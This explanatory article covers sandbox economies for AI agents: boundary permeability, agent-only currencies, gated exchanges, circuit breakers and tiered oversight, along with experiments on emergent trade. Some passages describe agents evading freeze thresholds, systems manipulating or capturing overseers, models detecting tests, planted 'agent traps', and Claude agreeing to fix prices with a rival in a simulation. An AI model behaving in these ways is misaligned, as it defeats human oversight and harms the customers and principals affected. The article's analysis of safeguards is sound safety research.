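# Sandbox economies for AI agents and how permeable their boundary with the human economy should be

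## What is a sandbox agent economy?

A sandbox agent economy is a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another, somewhat separate from the human economy. These markets have their own rules and sometimes their own currency. For example, suppose two people want a holiday in the same town on the same dates, and each asks a personal AI assistant to book it. Both assistants request the same hotel room from a third agent that handles reservations. One assistant knows that its user wants to be near the beach and needs a gym, while the other assistant's user cares more about public transport. The assistants bargain, and the first gives up its claim to the room in return for a payment from the second in a currency made for agents. The first assistant can later spend that payment on a request that matters more to its user.

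The story comes from *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, September 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that uses it to show what agents might buy and sell once many people have one. It also raises the question of how far the effects of such deals should reach. An agreement between two programs changes which room someone stays in, and it matters a good deal whether the payment can be turned into cash and whether a bidding mistake can affect the hotel's finances.

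An AI agent here is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps, including buying and selling. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares a language model that produces text on request to a copilot, and an agent to an autopilot. Agents vary in how independently they work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, covers only those that can do most tasks alone, even if they still consult the person or organization they act for on critical decisions.

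The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The term comes from law. Kolt quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative American summary of the common law, which defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees to do so. A program is not a person who can agree to anything, so the term applies to AI agents by analogy. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that an old problem carries over too, because nobody can spell out every preference to an agent, just as nobody can write a contract that covers every case. The holidaymaker in the story never told the assistant what a walk to the beach was worth in agent currency, so the assistant had to guess.

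A sandbox economy, by definition, need not be separate from the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues use a second term, permeability, to describe how far events in either economy can affect the other.

The word "sandbox" has two other common uses that can be confused with this one. In computer security, a sandbox restricts an untrusted program's permissions and access to resources (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026, *AI Sandboxes*). In regulation, a sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a supervisor lets firms try something on a limited scale and watches what happens. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority uses this approach, and the EU's AI Act provides for it.

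The three kinds of sandbox can sit inside one another. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same team, proposes running each agent in its own software sandbox inside the wider economic one. The earlier paper recommends piloting small agent economies in regulatory sandboxes, for example to run the energy grid of a university campus. But the three restrict different things. The hotel assistant could open only the files and services its software sandbox allows and still spend its user's whole holiday budget on a bad deal.

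### Origin and separateness

Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies by their origin and by how separate they are from the human economy. An economy is intentional if somebody built it on purpose, for example to run safe experiments, and emergent if it arose as a by-product of many people adopting agents. Its separateness ranges from permeable to impermeable, and most real cases fall somewhere in between.

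Intentional, impermeable economies are the easiest kind to find because researchers build them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from a team based mostly at Microsoft, simulates a market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The agents favoured the first offer they received so heavily that replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. The customers, Mexican restaurants and building contractors were all synthetic, so no real customers were affected by this bias.

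Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was just as deliberate, but its results had effects outside the sandbox. The company gave 69 employees a $100 budget each and had its Claude models buy and sell the employees' belongings for a week, with no human approval of any deal. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned. The employees then met and exchanged the actual goods.

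The closest example of an emergent and permeable economy is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Outside developers introduced a protocol called MBC-20, which lets an agent create tokens for itself by posting a short line of structured text. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, found that token transactions made up 62.8% of the 2.19 million posts collected over 61 days. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reports that agents on Moltbook also set up marketplaces to hire one another, with prices in their own tokens. An agent that linked a crypto wallet could claim its MBC-20 tokens on a public blockchain, outside the platform. It is unclear how much of this activity was emergent, because Moltbook does not check who is behind an account, and Ayan could not tell an agent acting alone from one directed by a person.

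The example for the remaining combination, emergent and impermeable, fits only partly. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, placed agents in closed worlds of six. Agents earned energy by solving security puzzles, lost some each day, and were eliminated when they ran out. They had no instructions to trade, but in most of these worlds they gave each other energy, and in some they made loans or exchanged votes for access to work. The trading was emergent, but the researchers had imposed the boundary. It is hard to find a case where the boundary emerged too. Tomašev and colleagues suggest only how one might, which is that practical difficulties in dealings between people and AIs may lead to some separation that nobody planned.

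### The two ends of the scale

Suppose the hotel assistants paid any willing seller in dollars, using their users' ordinary cards. Their trades would have no separate currency or rules, and no one could identify a point where value passed from one economy into another. Tomašev and colleagues therefore treat a fully permeable, emergent sandbox as equivalent in practice to AI agents taking part in the existing human economy. They still call it a "sandbox" so that they can compare it with the alternatives, and because they think present trends lead to a vast and permeable agent economy.

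They also argue that no single actor can change this. Permeability results from people's combined choices. A hotel chain that refused to deal with agents in dollars would mostly lose those bookings to a rival that accepted them.

A fully sealed sandbox is, in their word, "useless". Agents have to deal with people and businesses that want ordinary money. The hotel, for example, provides a real room and has to pay its staff. If agent currency could never buy or affect anything outside the sandbox, the assistant that gave up the room would have received nothing its user could value.

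Taken literally, "useless" is too strong, and it fits poorly with the same paper's suggestion that agents meant for high-risk sectors might first go through an impermeable sandbox. A sealed test market is useful because its results can still get out. Magentic Marketplace produced the finding about first offers, though no money or dinners came out of it. A test market that let out nothing, not even results, would be useless. It therefore makes more sense to ask what a boundary stops than whether it is closed.

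A boundary is called sealed, open or gated according to what its makers intend. A sealed boundary is meant to let nothing of value cross. An open boundary leaves crossings unrestricted. A gated boundary allows crossings only through defined and controlled channels, called gates, where somebody prices, limits, checks or logs what passes. *Distributional AGI Safety* favours gates as the practical option and applies them to data and computing resources as well as payments.

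### What crosses, and in which direction

Four kinds of thing can cross the boundary, each of them both ways.

| What crosses | Into the sandbox | Out of the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A user buys agent currency with dollars | An agent's owner cashes out its earnings |
| Goods and services | A cloud company sells computing time to agents | A deal between agents ends in a hotel stay |
| Information | Agents read news and outside prices | People read the sandbox's prices or records |
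| Participants | A person, or an outside firm's agent, joins the market | An agent that trades inside starts dealing with outside shops |

How easily money crosses a sandbox's boundary depends on whether people can exchange the sandbox's currency for ordinary money, or the reverse, and on what terms. People can typically buy fairground tokens with cash but can't sell them back to the stall. Moltbook's tokens were earned by posting, and holders could move them through a wallet to a blockchain and offer them for sale there, though they might not find a buyer. A stablecoin is a digital token backed by reserves and meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Agents that pay each other in stablecoins are therefore still closely tied to the dollar economy, even if their sandbox is closed in other ways.

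Even within one experiment, the boundary can be closed in one row of the table and open in another. Anthropic ran its office market four times in parallel, and only one run was real. In the other three, the agents haggled over the same belongings and no goods changed hands, but information still came out. By comparing runs, the company estimated that its stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than its weaker one did.

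The split is starker in a simulated town. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) simulated 100 agents that earned wages, ran businesses and set prices on the real geography of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents could pass money among themselves, but none of it could leave the town. The boundary was open to information in both directions. The simulation used a real map, and the researchers released the full record of the runs, 2.44 million agent decisions, for anyone to reanalyse.

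This openness does little harm in a research simulation but could do more in a working economy, as an example with invented numbers shows. A thousand agents bet with one another on how full a city's hotels will be. They bet in tokens that nobody can buy or sell for dollars, so no money crosses the boundary in either direction. But the betting prices are public, and 40 hotels with 50 rooms each check them every morning before setting their rates. One day a faulty bidding routine pushes up the price of a bet on a full Saturday by 30%. The hotels change their rates by half the percentage change in the betting price, so a $200 room now costs $230. If all 2,000 rooms still sell, the guests pay 2,000 × $30 = $60,000 more for that night, even though no tokens have left the sandbox.

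Information also flows into the sandbox. The agents watch the hotels' posted rates, and when those rise by 10%, the price of the bet rises by 8%.

This economy's permeability to money is 0 in both directions. Its permeability to information, measured by how much of a price change on one side shows up on the other, is 0.8 inward and 0.5 outward. The four numbers average 0.325. A second economy would have the same average if it kept its prices secret, making both information figures 0, but let people buy 65% of its tokens with dollars and cash out 65% of them. A cap on cashing out would have a large effect in the second economy but none in the first, where the hotels' guests lost their $60,000 without any conversion. The average is also doubtful because a share of tokens and the response of one price to another are different kinds of quantity. Any statement that an agent economy is "mostly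 closed" therefore needs to specify what it is closed to and in which direction.

### Leaks, spillovers and contagion

The extra $60,000 is a spillover, meaning an effect on the other side of the boundary, whether or not anyone broke a rule. Nobody broke one here, because the betting prices were public by design and the hotels were free to read them.

A leak is a flow across the boundary that the rules forbid or do not cover. If the owner of one of the betting agents privately sold the agent's token balance to a friend for cash, that would be a leak, even if it had no noticeable effect on anyone else. The practice is common in online games, where players use the term "real-money trading" for selling game currency or items for ordinary money, often against the game's rules.

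Contagion is a spillover in which distress on one side causes distress on the other. For example, the betting market might collapse, and hotels might take this as a sign of an empty season and slash their rates, leaving some unable to pay their staff. Guests who overpay for one night are also worse off, but that isn't contagion because nothing has failed. Tomašev and colleagues hold that any permeable sandbox carries some risk that a crisis inside it will set off a crisis in the real economy.

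*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, also describes a "leakage problem" that covers more than rule-breaking. An agent market has economic value because it can affect the real world, but any channel through which it does so could also let harm out, including channels its designers opened on purpose. The public betting prices were one such channel. The hotels used them because they were usually a good guide to demand, so the hotels also trusted them on the day they were wrong.

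## How would a bounded agent economy be built?

Tomašev and colleagues present the two main designs in the Google DeepMind papers introduced above, with a different reason for the boundary in each. *Virtual Agent Economies* focuses mostly on economic risk. Agents trade faster than people can react, so a failure in their markets could reach the human economy before anyone stepped in. *Distributional AGI Safety* focuses on the risk from what large numbers of agents might become able to do together.

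Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an AI system that can perform any task people routinely do. Most safety research assumes that it will arrive as a single system from one developer, who could test it before release. The patchwork AGI hypothesis, as Tomašev and colleagues call it, is that general ability will appear first in a network of narrower agents that hire or consult one another. In their example, one agent plans a financial report, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse the trends. None of them could produce the report alone. They expect costs to favour such networks, because the best models are too expensive for most tasks and cheaper specialists are good enough. A network might become general without anyone noticing, since there would be no single system to test.

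This is a conjecture, and it becomes less plausible as single agents become able to do whole jobs like that report alone. The proposed controls depend on it less than the paper's framing suggests, because Tomašev and colleagues expect them to help even if several AGIs, each general on its own, interact.

### Currency and exchange

Tomašev and colleagues propose an agent-only currency to partly insulate everything else from high-speed trading. If the hotel assistants settle their bargains in dollars, a burst of mistaken payments drains people's bank accounts. With credits that exist only inside the market, nobody loses dollars directly, though the mistake can still affect people through what the credits buy, such as by changing who gets the hotel room. The researchers also suggest running several specialised currencies, so that trouble in one is less likely to spread to the others.

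According to the paper, people are likely to exchange agent currency for ordinary money in both directions. An organisation might buy credits to secure computing time for its agents, or convert credits into a budget for actions in the real world. Regulators would have to ensure that these exchanges did not undermine the currency's purpose or the chosen level of insulation, perhaps by having people oversee them. The paper does not specify exchange rates, caps or who would supervise the exchanges.

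A supervised exchange could block large or sudden conversions and let small, recorded ones through. Suppose agents' owners hold credits worth $10 million and the exchange pays out at most $100,000 a day. If they all try to cash out at once, the last will wait 100 days. The cap protects the exchange from a run, but an owner who needs the money next week may not get it in time.

### Controlled inputs and outputs

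*Distributional AGI Safety* extends the boundary to information and actions. Agents would get outside data through vetted application programming interfaces (APIs), fixed sets of requests that one program can make of another. An assistant could request Saturday's rates from an approved hotel-price service but could not browse the hotel's website. This blocks many "agent traps", text planted online to hijack any agent that reads it. Errors from the approved service would still get through, as would any trap an attacker has slipped into its database, so Tomašev and colleagues add filters that screen incoming data.

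A person would check an agent's code, payments and messages before they left the sandbox and affected real systems. This would block any action the reviewer recognised as harmful, but the reviewer might still approve actions that are harmless one at a time and damaging in bulk.

*AESP* (2026), a payment protocol design, combines eight fixed policy checks with a queue for human review. It draws on *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), which sets out how authority and accountability should transfer when one agent delegates a task to another.

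### Owners and unique people

Every agent in the sandbox, including those created by other agents, would have an unforgeable cryptographic identifier in a central directory, linked to the verified legal identity of its owner. This would keep anonymous agents out. Registered agents could still do harm, but a court outside the sandbox could find the person or company behind a bad deal inside it and hold them legally responsible.

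*Virtual Agent Economies* describes a looser system, in which an agent or its owner controls the identifier without any central authority. *The Agent Economy* (2026) goes further and proposes a market that anyone can enter without permission, where agents have their own wallets and identities independent of any human operator. A gate that requires a legal owner would exclude these agents.

Knowing who owns an agent doesn't show how much it can safely spend, so Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, would set each agent's budget ceiling by testing whether it keeps to its instructions, resists invented facts and behaves well under pressure. The lowest result sets the ceiling, so an agent that reaches level 4 on two tests and level 1 on the third gets a level 1 budget. Certification fades with time, and an agent can hand a task only to another agent that has qualified for it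 independently. Baxi proves that an agent's "economic exposure" cannot exceed its ceiling, but this exposure is the total of the penalties in its contracts, and the harm to people outside those contracts could be larger.

If the market gives every user a free allowance of credits, one person could invent a thousand users and collect all their allowances, which is known as a Sybil attack. To prevent this, the market could require proof of personhood, which is evidence that each claimant is a distinct human being. Tomašev and colleagues mention BrightID, which relies on a person's connections to people it has already verified, and Worldcoin, which scans irises. They call the requirement a carefully controlled point of permeability because it lets one fact about the human world into the sandbox. Proof of personhood blocks duplicate claims but can't easily stop someone from paying other people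 to claim on their behalf.

### Internal walls and halts

Tomašev and colleagues would also divide the sandbox into nested sub-markets. An agent in a market for running code could not directly call one in a market for data access. Its request would have to go through a slower, monitored gateway. This would stop agents from combining abilities quickly and directly while still allowing requests that pass inspection, but it would also delay honest agents.

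The last part is a set of circuit breakers, named after the rules that pause trading on stock exchanges. Possible triggers include a surge in transactions between agents, or one group of agents taking too much computing power. The first response is local, such as raising transaction costs or limiting how many requests certain agents can make. The most severe response pauses all non-essential activity until overseers have identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. Halts can stop a fast cascade, but they don't prevent slow damage or anything that happens before the trigger.

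Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how sensitive such a breaker is to its setting. Their simulated market estimated the chance that each deal was harmful and froze any agent whose running score passed a threshold. With the threshold at 0.35, the average chance of harm in accepted deals was 0.300 and total welfare, the sum of the agents' gains, was 108.5. Loosening the threshold to 0.65 raised the chance of harm to 0.327 and welfare to 147. Tightening it to 0.20 raised the chance of harm to 0.335 and cut welfare to 38.

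The paper also tests a tax on transactions, which resembles the first stage of a halt. When the tax rose from zero to 30%, welfare fell from 136 to 72 and harm rose slightly. Most of the agents followed fixed scripts and could not change their behaviour to avoid the tax, so the result is weak evidence about agents that can. The evidence for the paper's main finding, that strict rules reduce welfare by 40% without improving safety, is even weaker, because that comparison also changed the mix of agents and the payoffs.

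One of their scenarios included agents scripted to stay just below the threshold at which they would be frozen. That market had the highest welfare of the seven they ran, but its average chance of harm was 0.353. Tomašev and colleagues anticipate this behaviour and recommend triggers that change over time and are hidden from agents.

### One booking from request to payment

Neither DeepMind paper follows a payment from start to finish, but the parts might fit together as in this example, which uses invented prices. A user asks her assistant to book a room for two nights for no more than $450. The central directory confirms the assistant's identifier and its legal owner. The user has already shown proof of personhood to collect her monthly allowance of 100 credits. The assistant requests prices through a vetted interface, and a filter checks the reply for hidden instructions. One suitable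 room is left, at $200 a night, and a rival assistant is also trying to book it.

The assistant offers the rival 12 credits to withdraw. A smart contract, a program that releases a payment once certain conditions are met, holds the credits until the booking agent's records show that the rival has withdrawn. Those records are in a separate sub-market for reservations, so the query to check them passes through a monitored gateway. A tamper-proof ledger records the deal, and automated overseers compare it with normal activity. If the assistant had made 10,000 offers in a minute, a circuit breaker would have slowed it down.

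No dollars have moved yet. The room costs $400, and because this payment affects the real world, the user must see and approve the price and terms before her card is charged. If she refuses, her assistant has spent 12 credits on a room she won't use, unless the contract made that payment depend on her approval too. If the rival's owner wants to cash in the 12 credits, the supervised exchange checks the owner's identity and the day's remaining limit, then pays out $6 at 50 cents a credit.

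### Why equal budgets need limited convertibility

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, the agent currency is also meant to stop people with more money or better agents from getting most of what is available. Tomašev and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory of fair shares, which relies on an auction where everyone has the same amount to spend. In their version, each user gets an equal stock of credits, and assistants bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets and priority in a queue. The outcome passes Dworkin's "envy test" if no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover credits to their own.

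Suppose Ana and Ben each get 100 credits. Ana badly needs a priority slot on a computing cluster tonight, so her assistant bids 60. Ben would like the slot but also wants a dataset, so his assistant bids 40. Ana wins the slot, and Ben has more left for the dataset. Now suppose anyone can buy credits for $1 each, and Ben buys 500. If his assistant still bids 40% of his budget, it bids 240 of his 600 credits, which is more than Ana has in total. Ben now gets the slot even though he wants it no more than before, and Ana would rather be in his position.

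A cap on purchases limits this advantage. If users can buy at most 10 credits a month, the richest can have 110 while the poorest have 100. If they can buy 500, the richest can have six times as many as the poorest. Tomašev and colleagues say only that exchange must not undermine the currency's purpose, but if that purpose is equal budgets, buying credits has to be banned or tightly capped. They cite a similar rule from work on community currencies, a kind of local money, that would forbid exchange or keep it to a low limit.

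Cashing out does less damage to equality, as long as the credits go back to the exchange and not to another user. But hotels still need dollars, and if users can put in only a few dollars, somebody else has to supply the dollars that hotels take out.

Two of the paper's proposals also conflict. It suggests that organisations could buy agent currency to secure computing time, but it also lists computing power among the resources to auction among bidders with equal budgets. A single currency can't serve both purposes, because buying it would make the budgets unequal. Two currencies might work, with one for sale and the other issued only as allowances.

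Even a perfectly closed currency would leave some inequality, because a more capable assistant can bid more cleverly with the same 100 credits, and a person with no assistant can't bid at all. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

### Open standards and closed markets

*Virtual Agent Economies* also calls for open, universal standards, so that agents from any provider can find each other, negotiate and pay. It predicts that the market will split into "walled gardens" without them. Three months later, in *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues called for separation from the open internet and from real financial systems, with firewalls between sub-markets. They described shared protocols as critical to enabling patchwork AGI, and warned that the agent economy may grow faster than its safeguards if connecting agents becomes almost free.

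Common technical standards are compatible with a controlled boundary up to a point. Telephone networks share standards, and a prison can still control its inmates' calls. A common standard could even carry the credentials checked at the boundary. But it would also let any agent deal with outside shops without extra engineering, so the boundary would depend much more on enforcement. One option Tomašev and colleagues raise is to make transactions with unregistered agents illegal.

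PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reports that rival AI firms are developing agent protocols together because they think it is essential that agents can communicate.

### Oversight at machine speed

Tomašev and colleagues accept that real-time human oversight will often be impossible because people are too slow. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, they add that a highly capable system might flood its reviewers with requests or manipulate them.

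*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes that human experts review only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases. AI overseers would watch all activity, enforce simple rules and flag anything suspicious. Automated adjudicators would then put temporary holds on the flagged accounts or transactions and gather evidence.

This could greatly reduce the number of cases people have to review. Suppose agents make a million transactions a day, the overseers flag 1% of them, and the adjudicators settle all but 2% of those. That leaves 200 cases a day for human reviewers. At ten minutes each, they would take about 33 hours, or a day's work for four or five people. If trading grew a hundredfold and the rates stayed the same, the work would require more than 400 reviewers. A group of agents could also make suspicious-looking deals on purpose to hide the one that matters.

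Tiers also weaken the original promise that a person approves every payment, because a person sees only the payments a machine flags. Harm that the first tier misses never reaches a human, and agents that stay just under a threshold are trying to avoid detection. Tomašev and colleagues note that attackers can manipulate AI judges too, and that layered defences work well only if the layers tend not to fail together. Overseers and traders running on the same underlying model might share the same blind spot.

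Tiered oversight therefore suits small, reversible payments better than large or irreversible ones, where it makes sense to keep requiring a person's approval every time. It also needs a trustworthy operator. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could capture the central infrastructure and disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons.

### Has anyone built one?

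As of early December 2026, no published pilot appears to have combined an agent-only currency, a supervised exchange and controlled outputs, though some projects have built parts of this design. *HSBC, Ant Digital Test AI-Agent Micropayments* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes a trial in which agents made payments of under $2 for services, settled in real time on a test network. The agents paid with tokenised deposits, digital tokens representing ordinary bank money, so the trial had no separate currency to insulate the human economy.

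Two research markets handle payments between agents but don't test an exchange with real money. In *Diagon* (2026), agents advertise tasks, bid for them and pay for the results, and the work runs in an isolated software sandbox. The buyer reviews the finished work and pays between half and all of the winning bid. The simulated town that Regmi and colleagues built has a ledger that accounts for all the money in every transaction.

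Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, works through an example of an international financial settlement in which separate bodies set the rules, do the work and judge the results. The example is a design exercise, and Ruan's foundation has an interest in it because the system would run on the foundation's token.

Much of the current effort is still basic research. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* announced a joint funding call of up to $10 million with several partners. Technion's notice of the call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026), lists *Distributional AGI Safety* first among three papers that inspired it. A realistic pilot would need agents from many owners, but most multi-agent systems today still consist of agents under one owner's direction, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety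 for a Multi-Agent World*.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is planning some of the rules a pilot would need. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the planned framework will cover agents' identity, the authority their principals give them, and who is accountable for what they do.

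## Do agent economies arise on their own or must they be designed?

In small experiments, AI agents start trading without being told to, but only where someone has built a world in which trade is possible and useful. The experiments differ in how much the researchers fixed in advance rather than left to the agents.

### Trade without instructions

Zhang and Shang ran the most direct test of whether agent economies arise on their own. They set up 24 closed worlds, each with six agents and lasting up to 25 days, and used GPT or DeepSeek models as the agents. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and lost 3 a day, plus 0.08 for every call to its model. Three security puzzles came up each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and an automatic checker confirmed the solutions.

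In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, agents sent each other energy 86 times, for a total of 135 units. The average transfer was about 1.6 units, or half a day's upkeep. In 34 cases the recipient could not have covered the next daily charge without the transfer, and 30 of those recipients were still running after the charge. Agents also made 20 loans across the 24 worlds.

The agents made loans that nobody had programmed, but the researchers supplied paid work, too few puzzles to go round, a tool for sending energy, private messages, regular elections and a rule that removed any agent that ran out of energy. The models had also learned from human writing, which often describes loans and campaign promises, so they didn't have to invent either.

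The rule for assigning puzzles made a large difference. In half of the main worlds, the winner of each election assigned them, and agents made 10 promises of work and completed 3 exchanges of a vote for a puzzle. In the other half, the winner had only the title, a program assigned the puzzles at random, and agents made no such promises or exchanges. One candidate offered another agent a puzzle for its support, won, gave all three puzzles to others and later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it". Letting the winner assign puzzles also increased inequality in both model families, though this result comes from six worlds of each kind.

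Zhang and Shang also ran a world without paid work. Its agents talked and voted but transferred nothing, which they take to suggest that trade needs production. The evidence is weak, because there was only one such world, and 2 of the 12 worlds with work had no transfers either.

### An auction for the right to act

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, started from the other end, with a market designed to solve problems. All the agents run on the same language model and differ in their instructions, their bids and their wealth in virtual money. A task goes through these steps:

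1. Each agent looks at the work so far and decides whether it has something to add.
2. Among those that do, the one with the highest bid acts.
3. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first agent to act pays the house.
4. The agent that acts last collects the reward if the task succeeds.

Suppose a planner, an executor and a verifier solve a maths problem in turn, with bids of 2, 3 and 4 and a reward of 10. The planner pays 2 and receives 3 from the executor. The executor pays 3 and receives 4 from the verifier, which then collects the 10. Their profits are 1, 1 and 6. If the answer is wrong, the verifier loses 4 and the other two still gain 1 each. After enough wrong answers, the verifier goes bankrupt and nobody pays the executor, so the losses move back along the chain.

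Between tasks, agents pay rent, and the system deletes those with negative wealth. It replaces them with altered copies of the richest agents and corrected versions of failed ones. The first time a new agent is eligible to bid, the system sets its bid just above the highest competing one, which guarantees it one trial. That bid never changes, so agents don't choose their bids. Qi and colleagues tried letting the models choose, but the fixed rule worked best. For the final tests, they switched off payments, rent and replacement, so the bids served only to rank the agents.

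The best-known result is on competition maths, where a population built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run. The average was 43.9%, lower than the 51.9% scored by a single "stronger" agent. That agent ran on the same model and was stronger only in that it could write full-length answers.

The population did better on financial research, averaging 52.5% against 45.0% for a single agent, but the test had only 20 questions, so the gap is one or two questions. Removing the auction lowered the score by 4.5 points, removing the copies of rich agents lowered it by 19, and removing the corrected versions of failed agents lowered it by 26.5. Most of the gain seems to come from replacing bad agents, and less from the bidding. According to John (2026), in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, an article from the Harvard institute behind the work, the team still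 plans to compare such populations with a stronger model given the same amount of computing power.

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar market against a stronger model. Agents bought and resold partly finished research questions, and learned how far to bid below what each step was worth to them. The market of cheap Gemini models answered 73.4% of questions correctly. A more capable Gemini model answered 78.8% correctly, at about ten times the cost, and one cheap model alone answered 48.4%.

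That market was fragile too. With a different method for learning bids, it scored 40.0%, below the single cheap model. In a simpler translation market with only one possible buyer at each step, the buyer offered almost nothing, so the seller couldn't cover its costs and went bankrupt. That left the step before it without a buyer, and the failure spread until the whole chain had collapsed.

### How much is designed

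| Experiment | Built in | Left to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Shang | Paid puzzles, scarce energy, elections, a transfer tool | Gifts, loans, campaign promises |
| Regmi and colleagues | A town with businesses, opening prices and tourists | Spending, work, changes to prices and wages |
| *Diagon* | A ban on doing one's own tasks, removal of the poorest agent | What to bid and for which tasks |
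| Qi and colleagues | Bids, payments, rent, bankruptcy | When to step in and what to do |

*Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney, 2026) offers a way to separate what must be designed from what arises on its own. What happens in an economy depends on its rules, what the agents can do, what they are trying to do, and chance. Only the rules have to be designed. In a small simulation, exact copies of 16 planning agents did the same work in the same way under different rules about copying. The economy had 40 participants if each copy counted as a new supplier, and 24 if it counted as extra capacity licensed from the original.

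All of these economies therefore combine designed rules with emergent behaviour, and they differ in how far the rules determine the outcome. *Diagon* is close to the designed end. Its agents cannot carry out their own tasks, so the amount of trade there is weak evidence of whether agents would choose to trade. The energy worlds are nearer the emergent end, but even there vote-buying appeared only where the winner controlled the work. A sandbox's designer can't list in advance every deal that agents will make, but can often decide what they have a reason to bargain over.

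These experiments don't establish how the unplanned economy that Tomašev and colleagues expect would develop. One research team controlled all the agents in each experiment, whereas that economy would grow out of separate choices by many owners.

### More tourists in a closed town

The simulated town in Pokhara shows how a closed economy may respond when outside demand rises. Regmi and colleagues could use its ledger to follow every rupee that tourists brought in. They call the increase a 12-fold demand shock, though their main figures come from comparing separate two-week runs with either 0.5 or 6 tourists arriving per hour.

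Business revenue was 4.62 times as high with more tourists. About 1.5 times as many businesses made a sale, and each of those took in about three times as much. Wages rose by only 3%, which could be chance, so they fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Agents changed the price of about 0.3% of menu items, whether there were more tourists or fewer.

Owners had tools to raise prices and pay but rarely used them. Agents set a price about 18 times in a typical run of 28,000 actions. The menus also started with preset prices that nobody had to change, and Regmi and colleagues can't tell how much of the rigidity came from their own design. They suggest that reminding owners they can raise wages might change the result, but they didn't test this.

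Money given directly to agents hardly moved either. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, who still held 96.7% of the money 13 days later. Human households typically spend 20 to 50% of a windfall.

The results do not establish that agent economies absorb shocks safely, because outcomes varied with the model and the length of the run. When the researchers replaced Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b, median wealth fell by 23% and agents moved between wealth groups 62% more often. They compared few and many tourists only with Qwen, so a town of agents running on another model might pass the extra money on. Agents' wealth rankings barely changed over two weeks, with a correlation of 0.964 between start and finish. Over 26 weeks the correlation was 0.752, though that figure comes from a single run.

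### Does a sealed test predict an open market?

If swapping the model or running the town for longer changes the result, opening the boundary could change it more. Many market experiments are also much simpler than the town simulation. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that they often have only two agents and a fixed way of interacting.

Even precise results from a simulated market can mislead. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) found that much of the apparent benefit of protective rules depended on the software set-up around the models, and that changing the sellers' incentives did not shift their profits in a consistent direction. If simulated sellers don't respond to profit as intended, the test can't show how a rule would restrain profit-driven sellers.

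Models may also recognise when they are being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found signs of this in GPT-5.2 roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real use. In simulations built to resemble real use, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones, so more realistic tests can remove much of the problem.

This makes bad behaviour in a sealed market hard to interpret. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a simulated contest in which Claude agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water at $3. Claude had also indicated that it knew the market was simulated, so it might or might not have done the same with real customers.

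Running a vending business is one of the few kinds of task that AI agents have done both in simulation and for real. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7, a much older model, ran a small office shop for about a month and came close to succeeding, but failed in some odd ways. Andon Labs, which built the simulation, also helped run the shop. Its co-founder Petersson says in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* that models behave "very differently in real life compared to in simulation". According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the revised simulation draws on lessons from real deployments and includes suppliers who try to exploit the agent.

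That order of events matters for a sandbox because its builders can simulate swindlers only once they know what swindlers do, and a sealed market with no real money gives swindlers little reason to take part. A sealed test can expose faults in the rules, such as an auction that collapses with one bidder, but it is much weaker evidence that a market will be safe once outsiders can profit from it.

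### When the currency buys nothing outside

Agents may also treat a currency differently when nothing depends on it. In four of their worlds, Zhang and Shang kept the energy balances but removed their effects, so an agent with no energy could carry on as before. Agents made 1 transfer in these worlds, compared with 41 in the matching worlds that kept the effects. Nearly all the drop came from the two GPT worlds, since the DeepSeek agents made hardly any transfers in either case. Agents still competed for puzzles and made 36 promises of work.

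In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of outside value more directly. They offered nine models a choice between a guaranteed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The tokens had no use at first, but the researchers then told the models that the tokens would determine someone's money or computing power, or how strongly an AI would be steered towards being helpful. Eight of the nine models changed their choices, and 18 of the 20 statistically reliable shifts were towards caution.

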